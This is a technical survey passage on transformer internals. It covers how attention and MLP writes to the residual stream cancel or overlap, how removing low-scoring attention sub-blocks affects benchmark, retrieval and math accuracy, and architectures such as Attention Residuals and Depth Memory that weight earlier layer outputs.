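Findings from the weights of MLP neurons are less consistent. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what each neuron reads with what it writes in 12 models. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen the direction they detect, while those in the last layers tended to weaken it. But Patrawala and colleagues found the strongest opposition between adjacent layers in the first two-thirds of the network. Both findings can be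 true, because a neuron can detect one direction and write against another, and because the neurons in these models can reverse the sign of their output depending on the input. The weights alone are therefore not enough to determine how much an MLP deletes.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) reports that across 18 models, the total contribution against the predicted word was typically seven times the net contribution in its favour. This total does not show how much attention heads remove or offset earlier writes, because it combines attention and MLPs and includes units in the same layer that offset each other. Oskin interprets most of the total as upkeep of the residual stream, not as support for a rival prediction.

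Within attention, a few heads appear to do most of the cancelling. Six heads removed almost all of one early write in gelu-4l, and copy-suppression heads supplied about a third of the repair in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL on the name task. Such heads can strongly affect a particular word's score without making attention writes oppose one another on average.

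## What happens when attention layers are removed or their outputs combined differently

Many of the vectors that attention sub-blocks add to the residual stream are short compared with the stream itself, especially in the second half of Llama models, so a model might not need all of them. When researchers delete whole attention sub-blocks from trained models, accuracy on multiple-choice tests often barely changes, but it can fall much further on long prompts, document search and multi-step mathematics. Other researchers have kept every sub-block's output and changed how the model combines them, which improves newly trained models.

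### How researchers choose what to remove

The usual method compares the stream before and after a sub-block. For attention, the score is

$$S_l = 1 - \cos(h_l,\; h_l + a_l),$$

averaged over a sample of text. Researchers remove the sub-blocks with the lowest scores, on the assumption that a sub-block that barely changes its input does little. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) already used a cosine of this kind to select whole layers.

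The score depends only on the relative write size $r$ and the cosine $c$ between the write and the stream. For short writes it is approximately

$$S_l \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^2 (1 - c^2).$$

Nothing in the formula compares the write with other writes.

A low score doesn't show that a sub-block's write duplicates another one. Suppose the stream is (10, 0, 0, 0). The first two sub-blocks each add (0, 5, 0, 0), the third adds (0, 0, 1, 0), and the fourth adds (0, 0, 0, 1). Their scores are about 0.11, 0.05, 0.002 and 0.002. The method would keep the first two sub-blocks, which write the same vector, and remove the last two, whose writes are unique.

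The same is true of whole layers, although *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) calls some layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B "idle" because the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after each one is above 0.95.

### Removing attention and removing MLPs

He, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Llama and Mistral models in *What Matters in Transformers?*. They calculated the scores on 256 passages of web text, then removed the lowest-scoring sub-blocks in one step without retraining the models. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks for Llama 2 and Mistral, and on four for Llama 3.

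| Model | Layers | Intact | 8 attention sub-blocks removed | Half of attention removed | 8 MLP sub-blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 70.3% | 69.8% | – | 53.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 68.2% | 68.1% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 73.9% | 73.7% | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 67.6% | 67.4% | 55.4% | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 73.3% | – |

Removing 32 of the 80 attention sub-blocks in Llama 2 70B lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing 32 MLP sub-blocks lowered it by 18. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy held up well with 12 attention sub-blocks removed but fell ten points when four more were removed. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don’t Need All of It* reports a similar tolerance in Llama 2 13B, which lost 0.9% on average when a third of its attention sub-blocks were removed.

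The effect of removing attention sub-blocks depends heavily on which ones are removed. On four of the benchmarks, intact Mistral 7B averaged 67.0%. It averaged 66.9% without the eight lowest-scoring attention sub-blocks, but only 49.6% without eight random ones, so even these benchmarks require much of the model's attention computation. Most of the low-scoring sub-blocks were in deeper layers, and removing the deepest sub-blocks first also gave 66.9%. This fits the layer-skipping tests of Csordás and colleagues, in which later layers had little effect on later tokens.

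He and colleagues also tried comparing a sub-block's input with its write alone, so that only the write's direction counted. Accuracy was 39.4% after removing the four attention sub-blocks this version selected, compared with 65.0% when the usual score was used in the same test. Guessing would give about 31%. Evidently, an attention write can point in a similar direction to the stream and still be essential.

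The usual score also has limits. Removing eight attention sub-blocks from Mistral 7B one at a time, and recalculating the score after each removal, left the model at 62.1%, almost five points lower than removing all eight at once. If the score measured importance well, recalculating it should have helped.

*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that attention also appears redundant in randomly initialized models. It attributes this to sparse attention patterns, similar token vectors, and small attention outputs. Averaging can explain the small outputs before training, because the average of 100 independent value vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 0.1. An untrained model has not learned to repeat anything, so its low scores must come from the architecture.

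### Retrieval, mathematics and long prompts

Most of these benchmarks only require the model to choose among given answers. He et al. also tested a version of Llama 2 7B on sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, with 2,000 to 14,000 tokens of examples in the prompt. Average accuracy fell from 65.6% to 61.4% without four attention sub-blocks and to 48.0% without eight. Their conclusion that the model maintained its performance is therefore true only for very small removals. Removing eight MLP sub-blocks instead reduced accuracy further, to 39.0%.

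On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, most of the tested models lost little accuracy with fewer than eight attention sub-blocks removed, but a Llama 2 7B model finetuned for mathematics deteriorated quickly. One problem describes ducks that lay 16 eggs a day, of which the owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A math-tuned Mistral 7B solved it with eight attention sub-blocks removed. With 12 removed, it wrote that 16 − 3 − 3 is 11 and answered $22 instead of $18.

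*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes a sharper contrast between tasks. Without attention in their top layers, models often still performed well at naming capitals, answering questions about a passage and processing news articles, but their accuracy on math exercises fell to chance in every case. The paper suggests that the model needs attention in all its layers for math because every token of an exercise matters to the answer.

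In document search, attention can matter more than the MLPs. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) examines models that turn a text into a single vector for comparison with other texts. One of them, E5-Mistral, takes this vector from the last token. It could no longer distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones when some of its attention layers were removed, but it largely kept this ability when MLP layers were removed. Removing attention layers did less harm to models that average the vectors of all tokens, probably because averaging collects some of a document's content without attention, whereas only attention can bring that content to the last token.

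How important a layer appears also depends on how researchers score the answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed whole layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops in scores.

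Small errors can add up when a model generates a long answer. If removing a layer gives each token a 0.5% chance of a mistake that makes the answer wrong, a one-token answer is almost unaffected, but only 37% of 200-token solutions avoid such mistakes. On GSM8K, removing certain single layers of Qwen3 8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

These tests removed attention and MLP together, but Song and colleagues also removed individual attention heads from the last layer of Qwen3 8B. Most removals made little difference, but some lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. A few late heads can therefore be crucial to multi-step reasoning, even though deep attention sub-blocks tend to have low removal scores.

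Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested how well it could look up stored key-value pairs. Removing one of the first few layers lowered its score by up to 80 points, while removing a later one left it nearly perfect. Later layers may still contribute in the intact model, since self-repair could hide the loss of a single layer.

### Learned weights instead of a plain sum

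Removing a sub-block takes its write away from all later sub-blocks. The Kimi team's *Attention Residuals* instead gives each later sub-block its own weights on the earlier writes. Let $v_0$ be the token's embedding and $v_i$ the write of the $i$-th sub-block, counting attention and MLP sub-blocks together. In a standard model, sub-block $t$ reads the sum $v_0 + \dots + v_{t-1}$ after normalization. With Attention Residuals, it reads

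$$x_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\big(w_t \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \exp\big(w_t \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

This is attention over depth instead of over tokens. For each sub-block, the model learns one vector $w_t$ that acts as a query. The attention weights still vary with the text because the writes do.

All the $w_t$ start at zero, which gives every earlier write the same weight. The sub-block then normalizes $x_t$, so an equal average gives it the same input as a plain sum, and training therefore starts from the standard design.

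Separate weights can recover information that a plain sum loses. Suppose one early write adds 3 along some direction and another adds −2. The standard stream contains only their sum, 1, so a later sub-block has no access to the two original values. With separate weights, the sub-block could read mostly from the write that added 3.

The Kimi team trained models of five sizes, with 194 to 528 million parameters active per token and linear attention in most attention sub-blocks. Attention Residuals lowered the loss at every size, from 1.719 to 1.692 in the largest model. According to curves fitted to these results, a standard model would need about 1.25 times as much compute to match a version of the method that uses fewer resources.

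They also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It matched or beat the standard version on all 15 benchmarks. Scores rose from 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU, from 53.5 to 57.1 on a competition mathematics test, and from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The team compared several ways of combining earlier outputs in a 16-layer model:

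| What each sub-block reads | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.766 |
| Sum with fixed learned weights (the earlier DenseFormer design) | 1.767 |
| Attention Residuals with weights that ignore the text | 1.749 |
| Attention Residuals over only the embedding and the last eight outputs | 1.764 |
| Attention Residuals over all earlier outputs | 1.737 |

Restricting the model to recent outputs removed almost all of the gain, so access to much earlier outputs seems important. It is less clear how much the weights need to adapt to the text, because weights that did not depend on the text gave more than half of the improvement in one design and none in DenseFormer.

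### What the learned weights show

In the same 16-layer model, sub-blocks generally gave the most weight to the write immediately before them, which is the same layer's attention write for an MLP sub-block and the previous layer's MLP write for an attention sub-block. MLP sub-blocks concentrated their weight on recent writes, while attention sub-blocks spread theirs more widely and kept some on the embedding throughout the network. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a 10-billion-parameter model.

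The Kimi team takes this pattern to mean that attention routes information across layers while MLPs work more locally. This is plausible, but the results are heat maps of average weights, which do not show how much sub-blocks rely on attention writes overall compared with MLP writes.

A write can also receive a large weight but add little if its norm is small, because the weights are computed from normalized writes. Attention-sink tokens likewise receive large weights but add little. *Attention Residuals* reports that some layers attract high weight regardless of the input.

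*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) used interventions to show that a source's average weight differed sharply from its causal importance in a model trained with a version of Attention Residuals. The study also gave an ordinary model weights that followed a fixed schedule favouring recent sources. These weights formed a regular pattern even though the model had learned nothing about routing.

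### Blocks of layers and shorter keys

The full method has to store every earlier write and, in large training runs, send it between machines. Block Attention Residuals reduces this storage and communication by dividing the sub-blocks into about eight groups and adding the writes within each group as usual. Each sub-block then reads a weighted mixture of the embedding, the sums of completed groups and the running sum of its own group. In the Kimi team's tests, this kept most of the improvement and slowed text generation by less than 2%. Kimi K3 uses eight groups for its 93 layers, so about 23 writes in each group are still simply added together.

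*DepthBench* (2026) reports that, until the first group was complete, sub-blocks in the early layers gave almost no weight to the running sum and kept reading the embedding instead. This affected two layers of a 16-layer model, five of a 24-layer model and eight of a 32-layer model. These layers contributed to the group's sum but did not build on one another's outputs, which may explain why the block version stopped benefiting from added depth.

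*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* changes only how the model calculates the weights. It compares $w_t$ with the last $r$ entries of each write instead of the whole write, but the mixture still uses the full writes. The table shows validation loss with eight groups.

| Parameters | Plain sum | Attention Residuals | Low-rank version | Entries used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.997 | 2.973 | 2.944 | 128 of 1,024 |
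| 1 billion | – | 2.800 | 2.780 | 384 of 1,536 |
| 4 billion | – | 2.738 | 2.706 | 640 of 2,560 |

The results for the two routed versions at 0.5 billion parameters are averages over three training runs, and the low-rank version did better in all three pairs. Average accuracy on eight tasks rose by 0.40 points at 1 billion parameters and by 0.57 points at 4 billion.

The study also measured how many sources the models effectively used, with the same entropy formula as effective rank. Just before the output layer, the 0.5-billion-parameter model without groups could draw on 49 sources. It effectively used 19 with standard weights and 37 with 64-entry keys. The models combined many sources even when they could have concentrated on a few, but using more sources did not always go with a lower loss.

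### A memory alongside the stream

González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, keep the plain sum and add a second store of earlier writes. In its simplest form, the model saves each write $v_i$ in a matrix together with a short key $k_i$:

$$M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top.$$

The next sub-block reads $h + Mq$, where $h$ is the ordinary stream and $q$ is a query computed from it. If the memory and the stream contain the same writes, this input equals

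$$h + Mq = \sum_i (1 + k_i \cdot q)\, v_i.$$

Each write keeps its weight of 1, and $k_i \cdot q$ is added to that weight. If $k_i \cdot q$ is −1, the write disappears from this sub-block's input but remains in the stream for later sub-blocks. The full method, Linear Depth Memory, chooses $M$ by least squares so that each key retrieves its write as accurately as possible, which reduces interference between similar keys.

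González-Martínez and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on 50 billion tokens and models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Lower perplexity is better.

| Method | 400 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 12.73 | 9.48 |
| Attention Residuals, full version | 12.35 | – |
| Attention Residuals, block version | 12.12 | 9.26 |
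| Parallel streams, as in DeepSeek-V4 | 12.23 | 9.25 |
| Linear Depth Memory | 12.08 | 9.15 |

Linear Depth Memory had the lowest perplexity at both sizes, although the newer methods differed only slightly. It also had the highest average accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters, but the block version of Attention Residuals was slightly more accurate at 400 million. The block version also had lower perplexity than the full version, the reverse of what the Kimi team found, so adding some writes together before weighting them does not always hurt performance.

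Shorter training runs at 400 million parameters tested which parts of the design matter. The plain-sum model's perplexity was 0.78 higher than Linear Depth Memory's. When sub-blocks read only the memory and not the stream, perplexity was 1.88 higher, which is worse than the plain-sum model, which has no memory. Replacing least squares with the simple sum $M$ raised perplexity by only 0.07, so most of the benefit came from having the extra memory. Storing copies of the stream instead of the individual writes raised it by 0.33, which suggests that access to separate writes is useful.

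The plain sum thus works well as a default in these models, but later sub-blocks cannot fully separate earlier writes that overlap, which limits how they can use those writes.

### Why better training results do not show waste

Models that combine sub-block outputs with learned weights perform better than standard models, but this does not show that standard models waste their attention writes, because the two kinds of model learn different writes. In a standard model, every sub-block learns to produce writes that are useful in a plain sum, and later sub-blocks learn to read that sum. Comparing a standard model's loss with that of a retrained model therefore does not measure how much any of the standard model's writes contributes. The same is true of comparisons with gated attention and exclusive self attention.

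A new design can also improve training without allowing the model to compute anything new. One version of the method in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* normalizes the whole write before selecting the last $r$ entries. The paper proves that, in the 24-layer model, this version can compute exactly the same functions as standard Attention Residuals if $r$ is at least 48. Converting trained standard models to this form without retraining raised their loss by less than 0.0001. Yet when trained from scratch with $r = 128$, this version reached a loss of 2.943, compared with 2.974 for the standard model. The standard model could already represent an equally good solution, so the narrower keys must have made one easier to find.
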